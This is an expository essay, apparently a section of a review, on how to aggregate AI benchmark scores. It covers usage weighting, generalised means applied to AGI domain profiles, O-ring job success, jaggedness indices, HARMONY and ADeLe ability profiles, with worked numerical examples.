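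Improving a model can also distort its score. Suppose images make up 10% of requests, and Model A scores 20 on them and 95 on everything else. Its weighted mean is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5. A new version scores 60 on images and the same as before on everything else. Users notice and send more images, which grow to 40% of requests. The new mean is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 81, which is 6.5 points lower even though the model has improved.

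Comparing the two versions with the same weights avoids that absurdity. The score rises 4 points with the old weights, from 87.5 to 91.5, and 16 points with the new ones, from 65 to 81. Both comparisons are correct, and the log provides no basis for choosing which to publish.

People may also fail to notice an improvement. In Gans's account of learning, cautious users avoid areas where they expect the system to fail, so they get no feedback there and may never discover that a new version handles those areas well. If scores were weighted by these users' logged requests, tasks in those areas would get no weight, even though the model had become useful for them.

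### Frequency and importance

Suppose 1% of a clinic's requests concern drug doses, and a mistake there costs 100 times as much as any other. Dose questions get a weight of 1% by frequency. If the clinic multiplies frequency by cost, their weight becomes

(1 × 100) / (1 × 100 + 99 × 1) ≈ 50%.

Gans suggests a correction of this kind for HELM, a suite that tests language models in many scenarios and on several measures besides accuracy. But a log records how often people ask about doses, not how serious a mistake would be. Somebody has to estimate that, so the weights are partly a judgement.

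Multiplying by cost still assumes that harm grows in proportion to error. A small error in a dose may do nothing and a large one may kill. To allow for this, Gans subtracts a further term that grows with the square of the error:

value = 1 − error/*q* − *φ*(error/*q*)²,

where *φ* sets how heavily large errors count. In an invented example with *φ* = 1, System H makes no error on 90% of tasks and an error of 2 on the rest, while System L makes an error of 0.3 on every task. H has the lower average error, 0.2 compared with 0.3.

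| User's tolerance, *q* | Average value of H | Average value of L |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (mistakes are cheap) | 0.976 | 0.969 |
| 1 (mistakes are costly) | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The better choice changes at a tolerance of 3.1. Two users with the same mixture of tasks can therefore have good reason to choose different systems, even though H has the lower average error for both.

### Tasks without a score

Reweighting cannot account for types of task that the test leaves out. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) sets out a statistical method for estimating deployment-weighted scores, and it formally requires that every type of task with some weight in use also have some chance of appearing in the test. To reweight the scores, an evaluator multiplies each test result by the task type's share of use divided by its share of the test. If its share of the test is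 zero, there is no result to multiply and the ratio is undefined.

Weighting by use also causes problems when a task type barely appears in the test. Suppose images are 40% of use but only 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. If the model's true success rate on images is 20%, the standard error on those ten questions is about 13 percentage points, which adds about 5 points of uncertainty to the weighted mean. With 200 image questions, it would add about 1 point.

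The same method assumes that a model succeeds equally often on a given type of task in the test and in use. Whether that is reasonable depends on how finely the evaluator divides the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, did well on college-level questions with diagrams but misread most clocks. Someone who reads dials all day could weight "reading images" correctly, use the college-level result as its score, and still be badly wrong about how often the model would succeed at their work.

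For rare tasks, the weights are easier to estimate than the scores. A firm with a million logged requests would have about 100 examples of a task type that makes up 1 in 10,000, enough to estimate its share fairly well. But to score the model on that type, someone would still have to grade the answers, and then do the same for thousands of others.

Gans proposes a shortcut, which is to combine a score for ordinary tasks with a score for rare ones:

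*S* = (1 − *π*)*S*_main + *π**S*_tail,

where *π* is the share of rare tasks in use. He suggests BIG-bench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, as a source for the second score. That only works if the rare tasks in the collection are about as hard for the model as the rare tasks the user brings, and a collection of 204 can include few of them.

### Weights from recorded use

Gans would take the weights from usage logs or other records of what people ask. A weighted score is easy to publish without such records. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) does this with a score that combines accuracy on four benchmarks.

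| Benchmark | Content | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School-level word problems in mathematics | 0.40 |
| MATH, levels 1 to 3 | The easier problems from a set of contest mathematics | 0.30 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 0.20 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.10 |

The researchers chose these weights themselves and call the result "an illustrative deployment-oriented summary". Mathematics gets 70% of the weight, which might suit a tutoring service but few other users. They also recalculate the score with equal weights and with weights that favour particular tasks, and they don't treat small differences between models as decisive. Any weighted score needs a check like this. Model A beats Model B when images are 15% of use but loses when they are 25%, so a user who is unsure of that share can't use the weighted mean to choose between them.

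Chatbot Arena, one of the benchmarks Gans reviews, comes closer to weighting by use because visitors write their own prompts, so common kinds of request turn up more often than rare ones. He thinks these prompts could provide a first estimate of the weights, which an organisation would then adjust for its own languages and kinds of work. But visitors may not make the same requests they would at work, and they may not vote for the more accurate answer. Someone who doesn't check the dial in a photograph, for example, may well vote for a wrong reading that is stated confidently. Surveys that sample tasks from occupations could supply weights for work that people don't yet use models for.

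## The view that the weakest domains should limit the score

Weighting by use changes how much each domain counts, but a weighted mean still lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Decision theorists call this a compensatory rule. With equal weights, Model A's 15-point lead in each of four domains exactly cancels its 60-point deficit to Model B on reading images. Critics of compensatory rules object that some failures can't be made up for elsewhere, since better algebra, for example, doesn't help an assistant that forgets everything overnight.

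Researchers have mostly had this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. It's hard to call a system general if it fails completely at one kind.

### The ten-domain AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the standard for AGI at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their ten domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad and narrow groups and underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. In reading and writing, for example, comprehension, composition and correct usage get 3 points each, and recognising letters gets 1. The framework describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions, so people can grade a model by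 hand and may disagree about the marks.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
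| **Total** | **27** | **58** |

The total is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain percentages. (The detailed marks for GPT-5's working memory add up to 4, not 5, so Hendrycks and colleagues also quote a total of 57.) Both models score zero for storage because they couldn't retain new information, such as the name of someone introduced to them the day before.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare an artificial mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. Their total score, however, can be high even when one domain scores zero. They acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% and zero for memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the domain scores as well as the total.

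The comparison does not include newer models. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) relies on the 2025 scores.

### Generalised means

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten domain scores but combines them differently. He uses the generalised mean, which raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results and then reverses the power:

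*G*_p = ((*x*₁^*p* + *x*₂^*p* + … + *x*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

The exponent *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores.

| Exponent | Kind of mean | Calculation for Model A | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | (4 × 95 + 20) / 5 | 80 | 80 |
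| 0 | Geometric | (95⁴ × 20)^(1/5) | 69.6 | 80 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 5 / (4/95 + 1/20) | 54.3 | 80 |
| −∞ | Minimum | the lowest score | 20 | 80 |

Model B scores 80 in every domain, so its overall score is the same whatever the exponent. For Model A, a lower exponent gives the score of 20 more influence. In the harmonic mean, that score contributes 1/20 = 0.05 to the bottom of the fraction, while the four scores of 95 together contribute 0.042. Raising image reading from 20 to 40 would add 4 points to the arithmetic mean, as would raising the other four domains from 95 to 100. The first change would add about 20 points to the harmonic mean, and the second would add about 1.

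Fourati considers the minimum too crude, because it changes only when the weakest domain does. He calculates the mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve:

area = ½ ∫ *G*_p d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1.

Five points give a rough answer. Model A's values at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 are 54.3, 62.2, 69.6, 75.5 and 80. Counting the two end values at half weight gives an average of (27.15 + 62.2 + 69.6 + 75.5 + 40) / 4 ≈ 69, compared with 80 for Model B.

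The two real models lose far more, as Fourati's results show.

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

On the arithmetic mean, GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI. On the area, it is less than a quarter of the way.

The exponent doesn't change the target score, because a system with 100% in every domain scores 100% on all of these means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues as requiring parity across the full profile. On that reading, GPT-5 fails to meet the definition whichever mean we use, and the exponent only changes how far short it appears to fall.

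*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which rates what AI agents can reliably do, also avoids the arithmetic mean. It combines its measures using a weighted geometric mean and includes a penalty for jaggedness.

### Seventeen benchmarks treated as domains

Fourati also applied his measure to 17 benchmark scores that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro, treating each benchmark as a separate domain. The benchmarks include Humanity's Last Exam and tests of coding, video and long documents. Gemini 3 Pro led at every exponent, with an area of 67%. The means below are calculated from the published scores.

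| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 |

GPT-5.1 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean but behind it on the geometric mean. The reversal is due to ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark that tests whether a model understands what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 would also lead on the geometric mean, by 46.2 to 42.7. The geometric mean's ranking is useful here because this weakness matters to anyone who wants a model to operate a computer.

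It can also exaggerate small differences. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.5%. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so this half-point gap counts as much as a gap between 90% and 45% on another benchmark. (Other changes of scale can reorder models as well.)

The 17 benchmarks also lack a common human standard. In the ten-domain score, 100% means the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. In Google's table, a low score may mean only that the test is very hard, as Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be. A rule that gives the lowest score the most influence may therefore pick out the hardest test rather than the ability in which the model is furthest behind people.

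### What a zero does to the result

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero, however well it did elsewhere. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with one millionth, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. Recalculating from the published domain scores shows that the geometric mean depends heavily on the value chosen.

| Floor (on a scale from 0 to 1) | GPT-4, geometric mean | GPT-5, geometric mean | GPT-5, area |
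|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.2% | 16% | 24% |
| 0.0001 | 1.5% | 25% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 39% | 36% |

Each time the floor rises a hundredfold, GPT-5's geometric mean grows by a factor of 100^(1/10) ≈ 1.58. The area changes less, because the floor hardly matters for exponents close to 1, but it still rises by half between the first row and the last. Nothing we know about GPT-5 gives us a reason to prefer one floor over another. The result also depends on the units. With a floor of one millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean is 10% if scores run from 0 to 100, as in Fourati's main formula, and 16%, his published figure, if they run from 0 to 1, as in his appendix.

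The marks aren't precise enough to support this either. Hendrycks and colleagues give whole points, so a model with a little ability could still receive a zero. They list GPT-5 at 0% for storage in their table but describe current models as "near 0%" in their discussion. The difference hardly affects the arithmetic mean, but with Fourati's floor, a model that scored 1% for storage and otherwise matched GPT-5 would have a geometric mean of 39% instead of 16%.

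Fourati tests a larger improvement in a speculative case that he labels "GPT-6?", raising storage from 0% to 30% and leaving GPT-5's other scores unchanged. The arithmetic mean rises from 58% to 61%. By the same recalculation, both the geometric mean and the area rise to about 55%. More than half of the gain in the geometric mean comes from the first percentage point of storage.

Newer systems could make this a practical problem. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to score higher than GPT-5 when it runs as an agent, particularly on memory, though this is a guess, not a measurement. An agent can save notes to a file and read them later. Hendrycks and colleagues think some similar workarounds, such as relying on very long inputs, hide a missing ability. One grader might therefore give the notes 3 points out of 10 and another none. If the rest of the profile matched GPT-5's,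 this disagreement would change the arithmetic mean by 3 points and the geometric mean by 39.

### Where one domain ends and another begins

Storing memories and retrieving them could reasonably count as a single domain, long-term memory. GPT-5 would then score 20% in it, the average of 0% and 40%. With nine domains instead of ten, its arithmetic mean would rise from 58% to 62% and its geometric mean from 16% to 55%, even though its memory would be no better.

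Dividing domains more finely has the opposite effect when a model scores zero on one of the narrower abilities. In his appendix, Fourati applies the geometric mean to the abilities within each domain. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19% because it got zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, which is worth a tenth of the domain's marks. Its auditory score falls from 60% to about 1%, although it got full marks for recognising speech.

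Fourati concludes that the original domain scores are inflated and that even an area of 24% is generous to GPT-5. The same results can also count against his method. Rhythm carries only a tenth of the auditory marks, but by his calculation an adult who couldn't keep a beat at all and was otherwise perfect would score 25% for auditory processing. If abilities were divided more finely, almost everyone would score zero on at least one.

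Psychological theory doesn't determine how to divide abilities into domains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory but uses five domains. It gives half the weight to sensing and movement combined, and the other half to the average of four kinds of reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch.

Fourati's case for a strict rule also draws on human psychology. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and limits on working memory can limit reasoning. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage, so a severe weakness in one domain need not lower the score in another. The weakness may still prevent the model from doing work that requires both.

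### The comparison with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati argues that the area agrees better with hard outside tests than the arithmetic mean does. He compares GPT-5's area of 24% with its scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. GPT-5 scored about 18% in its Pro version and 10% at its high reasoning setting. GPT-4's area was 7%, and it scored about 6% on a different test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

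Two models, each matched to a different test, provide very little evidence. The percentages also measure different things. The 24% is an area that describes a model's profile relative to a proficient adult, while the 18% is a score on particular puzzles. Easier puzzles would raise the 18% without changing the 24%.

Fourati's other results fit the claim poorly. Gemini 3 Pro's area over the 17 benchmarks was 67%, much closer to its arithmetic mean of 72% than to its 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, which was one of the 17. The comparison also depends on which ARC test is used. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5, a later model than GPT-5, scored 0.43% on the next version of the test, which puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments. Anyone who treats agreement with ARC-AGI-2 as support for the area should also count disagreement with ARC-AGI-3 against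 it.

ARC-AGI also covers too little to test a measure of balance across domains. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these tests, describes ARC-AGI as a test of how systems generalise from very little evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues place it under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored 70%. Memory storage lowered GPT-5's area the most, but the puzzles don't test whether a model remembers anything the next day. A better check would be to test, across a few dozen models, whether the area predicts success on long, varied jobs better than the arithmetic mean does.

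### Jobs in which every step must succeed

The case for a strict rule is clearest for work done in steps. Suppose a job has five steps, one from each domain in the invented test, and fails if any step fails. If the failures are independent, the chances multiply:

Model A: 0.95⁴ × 0.20 = 0.16

Model B: 0.80⁵ = 0.33

Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Each result is the model's geometric mean, as a fraction, raised to the fifth power, so the geometric mean ranks models correctly for jobs of this kind. It needs no floor, because a model that cannot complete one of the steps will never finish the job.

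The minimum is useful when failures overlap completely, meaning that whenever the model fails an easier step, it also fails the harder ones. The chance of finishing is then the chance of completing the weakest step, which is 0.20 for Model A and 0.80 for Model B.

Other work needs only one success. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) gives the example of scientific research in which answers are easy to check, so a single correct proof solves the problem. A model's best performance then matters more than its worst. Exponents above 1, which are outside Fourati's range, favour high scores in this way. At plus infinity, the generalised mean is the highest score, which is 95 for Model A and 80 for Model B. The right exponent therefore depends on the work. This fits a wider argument in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) that how well a benchmark result supports a claim can vary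 greatly from one claim to another.

Coey's reply to the O-ring argument is that the model doesn't have to do every step. Suppose a person who succeeds at each step with probability 0.9 takes over wherever the model is worse:

Model A with the person: 0.95⁴ × 0.90 = 0.73

Model B with the person: 0.90⁵ = 0.59

Model A performs worse than Model B on its own, but is more useful when working with a person. The person only has to do the image reading for Model A. With Model B, the person has to take over all five steps, so the model contributes nothing.

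Coey thinks worst-case scores mislead when a system is very uneven, because by the time its worst domain reaches human level, its average and best will be far above that level. An evaluator who watched only Model A's minimum would see a score of 20 and miss that it already does four of the five steps better than the person. Coey calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator here, "closer to the opposite of caution". Worst-case performance still matters most when one failure can do irreversible harm, as in Coey's example of a chatbot that triggers psychosis.

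The reply assumes that somebody knows which steps to hand over. If the person takes only half of the image-reading steps and Model A attempts the rest, the chance of finishing the job is

0.95⁴ × (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.45,

which is worse than the 0.59 the person would achieve alone. The person has to take at least three-quarters of them before Model A is any help. Coey points out that an AI system able to predict when it should hand over a task would be economically valuable.

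Some jobs are also hard to divide. If the image reading can't be separated from two of the other steps, the person has to do all three, and the chance of success with Model A falls from 0.73 to 0.90³ × 0.95² = 0.66. If the job can't be divided at all, it is best for the person to do everything, and Model A's four strong domains don't help. Coey expects this to change, because firms that can reorganise jobs into separate tasks will have a large incentive to do so.

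## The view that the profile should be published with a measure of spread

A strict rule still produces only one number. Model A is excellent in four of the five domains, yet its harmonic mean is 54.3, the same as that of a mediocre model that scores 54.3 in all five. Some researchers would therefore keep the ordinary mean and publish it with the score in each domain and a measure of how widely those scores vary.

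The usual figure for this is the standard deviation. Model A's scores differ from their mean of 80 by +15 in four domains and by −60 in the fifth, so its standard deviation is

√((4 × 15² + 60²) / 5) = √900 = 30.

Model A has a mean of 80 and a spread of 30, while Model B has a spread of 0. A reader who saw both figures for Model A would know to check its domain scores before relying on it.

The standard deviation doesn't show whether the outlying domain is a weakness or a strength. A model that scored 25 in four domains and 100 in the fifth would also have a standard deviation of 30. One remedy is to add a low percentile, such as the score that a tenth of the domains fall below. This works badly with few domains. A common method of interpolation puts Model A's tenth percentile at 50, which isn't close to its score in any domain. A low percentile can also miss isolated failures. If a model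 scored 95 in 49 domains and 20 in one, its tenth percentile would be 95, while its standard deviation would be 10.5.

Neither figure is much use without the mean. If scores run from 0 to 100 and average *M*, their standard deviation can't exceed √(*M*(100 − *M*)), which is 40 for a mean of 80 and about 22 for a mean of 95. Spread therefore tends to shrink as scores approach the maximum. Some researchers divide the spread by the mean, or use the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models' scores differ between languages, argues that these relative measures can hide large gaps. Even the model with the lowest Gini coefficient had an average gap between its best and worst languages of about a third of the mean score. A model that scored 10 in every domain would also count as perfectly even on these measures, despite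 its low scores.

No measure of spread shows where a model is weak. If Model A's 20 were in law instead of image reading, its mean would still be 80 and its spread would still be 30. But the lawyer and the person transcribing dials should each make the opposite choice, so they need to see the profile itself.

### Jaggedness measured against people

A score of 60% is poor on a test where most people get 95%, but remarkable on one where most people get 20%. The standard deviation of raw scores doesn't account for this difference. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose an index that compares scores with human performance. They work at Google DeepMind, and their example compares two of Google's models.

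For each task *i*, they subtract the human mean *μ*ᵢ from the model's score *x*ᵢ and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*ᵢ:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ.

A *z* of 1 means the model is one human standard deviation above the human average. The *z* values are then clipped, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Without this step, a single task at which a model was vastly superhuman could dominate the result. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped values.

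The two tasks in the example are AIME 2025, a 15-question American mathematics contest for secondary-school students, and ARC-AGI-1, an earlier and easier version of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | *z* | Gemini 3 Pro | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
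| **Mean *z*** | | | | **0.49** | | **1.38** |
| **Jaggedness index** | | | | **1.50** | | **0.91** |

With two tasks, the standard deviation is half the difference between the two values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 = 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. The newer model is better on average and less jagged. Morris and colleagues attribute the drop in jaggedness to visual reasoning having improved more than mathematics. They use the two tests only to illustrate the method and leave the measurement of real models to later research.

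An index of 0 means that a model is equally far above or below people on every task. A model with that index isn't necessarily good, or even as good as people, so the mean *z* has to appear beside it.

### What happens when models reach full marks

The fall from 1.50 to 0.91 may also be explained by the limited room for improvement in mathematics. Gemini 3 Pro lost 0.75 points there, 58% fewer than the 1.80 lost by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of wrong answers on the puzzles also fell by 58%, from 59% to 25%, so by this measure the model improved equally on both. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was already so close to full marks in mathematics that its score could rise by at most another 0.51 human standard deviations, compared with 2.59 on the puzzles, so the gap was likely to narrow.

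A model with perfect marks on both tests would have a *z* of (15 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.50 in mathematics and (100 − 64.2) / 22.8 = 1.57 on the puzzles. Its index would be

(2.50 − 1.57) / 2 ≈ 0.47.

Any model with perfect marks on both tests gets 0.47, whatever its other abilities. The number reflects how people score on the tests, since full marks are rarer among the contestants than among the people who tried the puzzles.

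The index can rise as a model improves. A model with full marks on the puzzles and 11.74 in mathematics would have a *z* of 1.57 on both tests and an index of 0. If it learned to answer the remaining mathematics questions, its index would rise to 0.47. Saturated tests therefore have to be replaced before a fall in jaggedness can count as evidence that models are becoming more even, but replacing them makes old and new values hard to compare.

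A different conversion would weaken this effect. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of online psychology experiments, converts *z* into the share of people that the model would outperform if human scores followed a normal curve. An average participant gets 0.5, and very high scores approach 1 without clipping. Perfect marks on the two tests above would become 0.994 and 0.942, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. On the same scale, the standard deviation would be 0.41 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.15 for Gemini 3 Pro. The drawback for anyone who wants to detect dangerous peaks in ability is that a model slightly better than nearly everyone looks almost the same as one that is far better.

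### Which people and which domains

The two tests in the example use different human baselines. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics figures as those of experts, but the puzzle figures as those of people in general. Suppose that ordinary adults would answer one contest question correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both Gemini models would then be more than eight standard deviations above them, which counts as 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.91 to 1.26. Neither baseline is wrong, but a published index needs to state which it uses. Comparison with experts is useful to an employer of mathematicians, while comparison with ordinary adults shows how misleading it would be to judge a model as we judge a person.

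Clipping can hide progress on tasks that almost everyone finds easy, because human scores on them vary little. The best model score on ClockBench rose from 13.3% to 66.7% in a year, compared with 90.7% for people. If the human standard deviation were 6 points (an invented figure), the best model score would have risen from 12.9 standard deviations below the human score to 4.0 below. Clipping would set both to −3, so the index would not change.

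Morris and colleagues describe three ways to choose the domains. Evaluators can use human cognitive abilities, which give a manageable list of ten to twenty but may leave out things that only machines do. They can use practical skills, which employers understand more easily, but one official American list has 232 work activities and a European one has about 14,000 skills. Or they can use the tasks that people actually give to models, which change over time and always describe past use.

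The spread also depends on the number of domains. Model B scores 80 in all five domains, so its spread is 0. If each 80 were the average of 100 on one half of the domain and 60 on the other, the spread over the ten halves would be 20. Splitting domains can raise the spread but can't lower it, provided the parts of each domain keep its total weight. Two models' spreads are therefore comparable only if they are measured over the same domains.

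### HARMONY

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, use the data to identify the domains. Their measure, HARMONY, is calculated for one model on one benchmark and is meant to show how well the average represents the model's performance on different kinds of question.

A program first groups the questions by how similar the model's probabilities for possible words are when it answers them. It tries every number of groups from 2 to 20 and keeps the number that separates the questions most cleanly. The groups can therefore differ from model to model.

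Suppose there are *k* groups. Group *i* contains a share *w*ᵢ of the questions, and the model's accuracy in it is *a*ᵢ. If *μ* is the model's overall accuracy, each group receives a closeness score

*K*ᵢ = exp(−((*a*ᵢ − *μ*) / *b*)²),

which is 1 for a group exactly at the average and falls towards 0 for groups far above or below it. The bandwidth *b* sets how quickly it falls. The program multiplies each group's closeness by its size and divides by the total, so that the results *p*ᵢ add up to 1:

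*p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*K*ᵢ / Σ *w*ⱼ*K*ⱼ.

HARMONY is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

*H* = −(Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ) / ln *k*.

It is 1 when all the shares are equal and near 0 when one group has almost everything.

The program calculates the bandwidth from the group accuracies. It takes their median, measures how far each group is from that median, and multiplies the median of those distances by 1.4826, with a minimum bandwidth of 2 percentage points. When the accuracies are more spread out, the bandwidth is usually larger, which largely cancels the effect of the wider spread. The following values come from applying the formula to invented results.

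| Accuracy in five groups, % | Share of questions in each group | Standard deviation of the accuracies | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | equal | 0 | 1.00 |
| 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 | equal | 7.1 | 0.87 |
| 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | equal | 14.1 | 0.87 |
| 95, 95, 95, 95, 85 | equal | 4 | 0.86 |
| 95, 95, 95, 95, 20 (Model A) | equal | 30 | 0.86 |
| 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 60%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0 | 0.76 |

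Model A gets the same HARMONY with 20% on images as it would with 85%. In both cases the image group is too far from the average to receive any noticeable share, and the other four groups divide everything equally. In the last row, the model performs equally well on every group, but HARMONY is lowest because one group contains most of the questions. A low value can therefore result from uneven performance or uneven group sizes, and HARMONY doesn't show which.

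Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend this mixture. If most of a biology test is about animals, its average is a poor guide to biology as a whole, and they want the measure to reflect that. They chose entropy over variance because they were interested in how performance is distributed across the groups and wanted a scale from 0 to 1. But a person deciding whether to trust a model usually wants to know how big the differences are, and HARMONY gives little information about that. In their results, Qwen3-4B has a value of 0.76 on a college biology exam, where its accuracy in three groups ranged from 72% to 89%. Qwen3-8B has a higher value, 0.82, on a college physics exam, even though its accuracy in seven groups ranged from 18% to 100%.

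They measured HARMONY on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 open-weight models from five families (their appendix lists 34), and found that it varied considerably between benchmarks. They then removed between 5% and 50% of the questions in each benchmark, choosing questions that closely resembled others and removing more where HARMONY was low. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, often by more than chance would explain.

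Removing more questions from some benchmarks than from others could produce that pattern. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same proportion removed from every benchmark, and low-HARMONY benchmarks were still the ones whose scores tended to shift. This is good evidence that some averages depend heavily on how many questions of each kind the test contains. It doesn't show that the smaller test has the right mixture, and the researchers describe pruning as a way to diagnose benchmarks rather than build them.

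The spread can also change while the mean hardly moves. During the training of two OLMo 2 models, HARMONY dipped and then rose steadily, but accuracy improved only slightly. HARMONY fell with model size in the Qwen and Llama families and rose with it in the Gemma and OLMo families.

HARMONY values depend on how the questions are grouped. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues used fixed groups based on the wording of the questions, the new values correlated at 0.90 with the old ones but differed from them by 0.11 on average. Many models differ from each other by less than that, so a gap of a few hundredths means little. They recommend HARMONY as a supplement to the scores for each group, not a replacement.

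### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Like Epoch's formula, a profile by subject can't predict how a model will do on a kind of task that nobody has tested. ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", avoids this by rating the task itself.

The ADeLe Team defines 18 abilities and forms of knowledge, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of different sciences. For each one, experts wrote a rubric that describes increasing levels of demand, and a language model uses the rubrics to rate questions. The team then plots how often a model succeeds at each level. The levels at which its performance begins to break down form the model's profile. A predictor compares a new question's demands with this profile to predict whether the model will answer the question.

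The team tested the predictions on 15 models, using a statistic called the AUROC. If we pick at random one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the AUROC is the chance that the predictor rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| | New questions from tasks already seen | Questions from unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
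| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Mean of 15 models | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Lowest of 15 models | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Accuracy fell only slightly on tasks that were new to the predictor, which suggests that the ratings help predict performance on other kinds of task. This is the strongest result in favour of profiles by ability, since a user with a rare task could rate it without waiting for a benchmark. But with an average AUROC of 0.80, the predictor still ranks a question the model fails above one it answers correctly one time in five. The AUROC also doesn't show whether a model succeeds 90% of the time on questions to which the predictor gives a 90% chance, because it measures only the order.

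The ratings can also show when a benchmark's name is misleading. The team compared what 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with the abilities their questions require, and gave nine of them a validity of 0%. If the ratings are right, a column headed "reasoning" in a published profile may measure something else.

The tested models date from early 2025 or before, and the team acknowledges that much more powerful ones have appeared since. A more serious problem is that the rated abilities come from the study of people. Reading a clock is easy for people, so a rubric based on human abilities could easily rate it as easy even though models found it very hard. Ability profiles are least likely to predict the failures that surprise people most, unless one of the rated abilities happens to capture what the models lack.

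### Profiles applied to workplace tasks

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, apply a method like ADeLe's to workplace tasks. They argue that organisations need predictable failures more than high averages. If a system fails only when a task requires long-range planning, staff can do those tasks themselves, but if it fails unpredictably, they have to check all its work.

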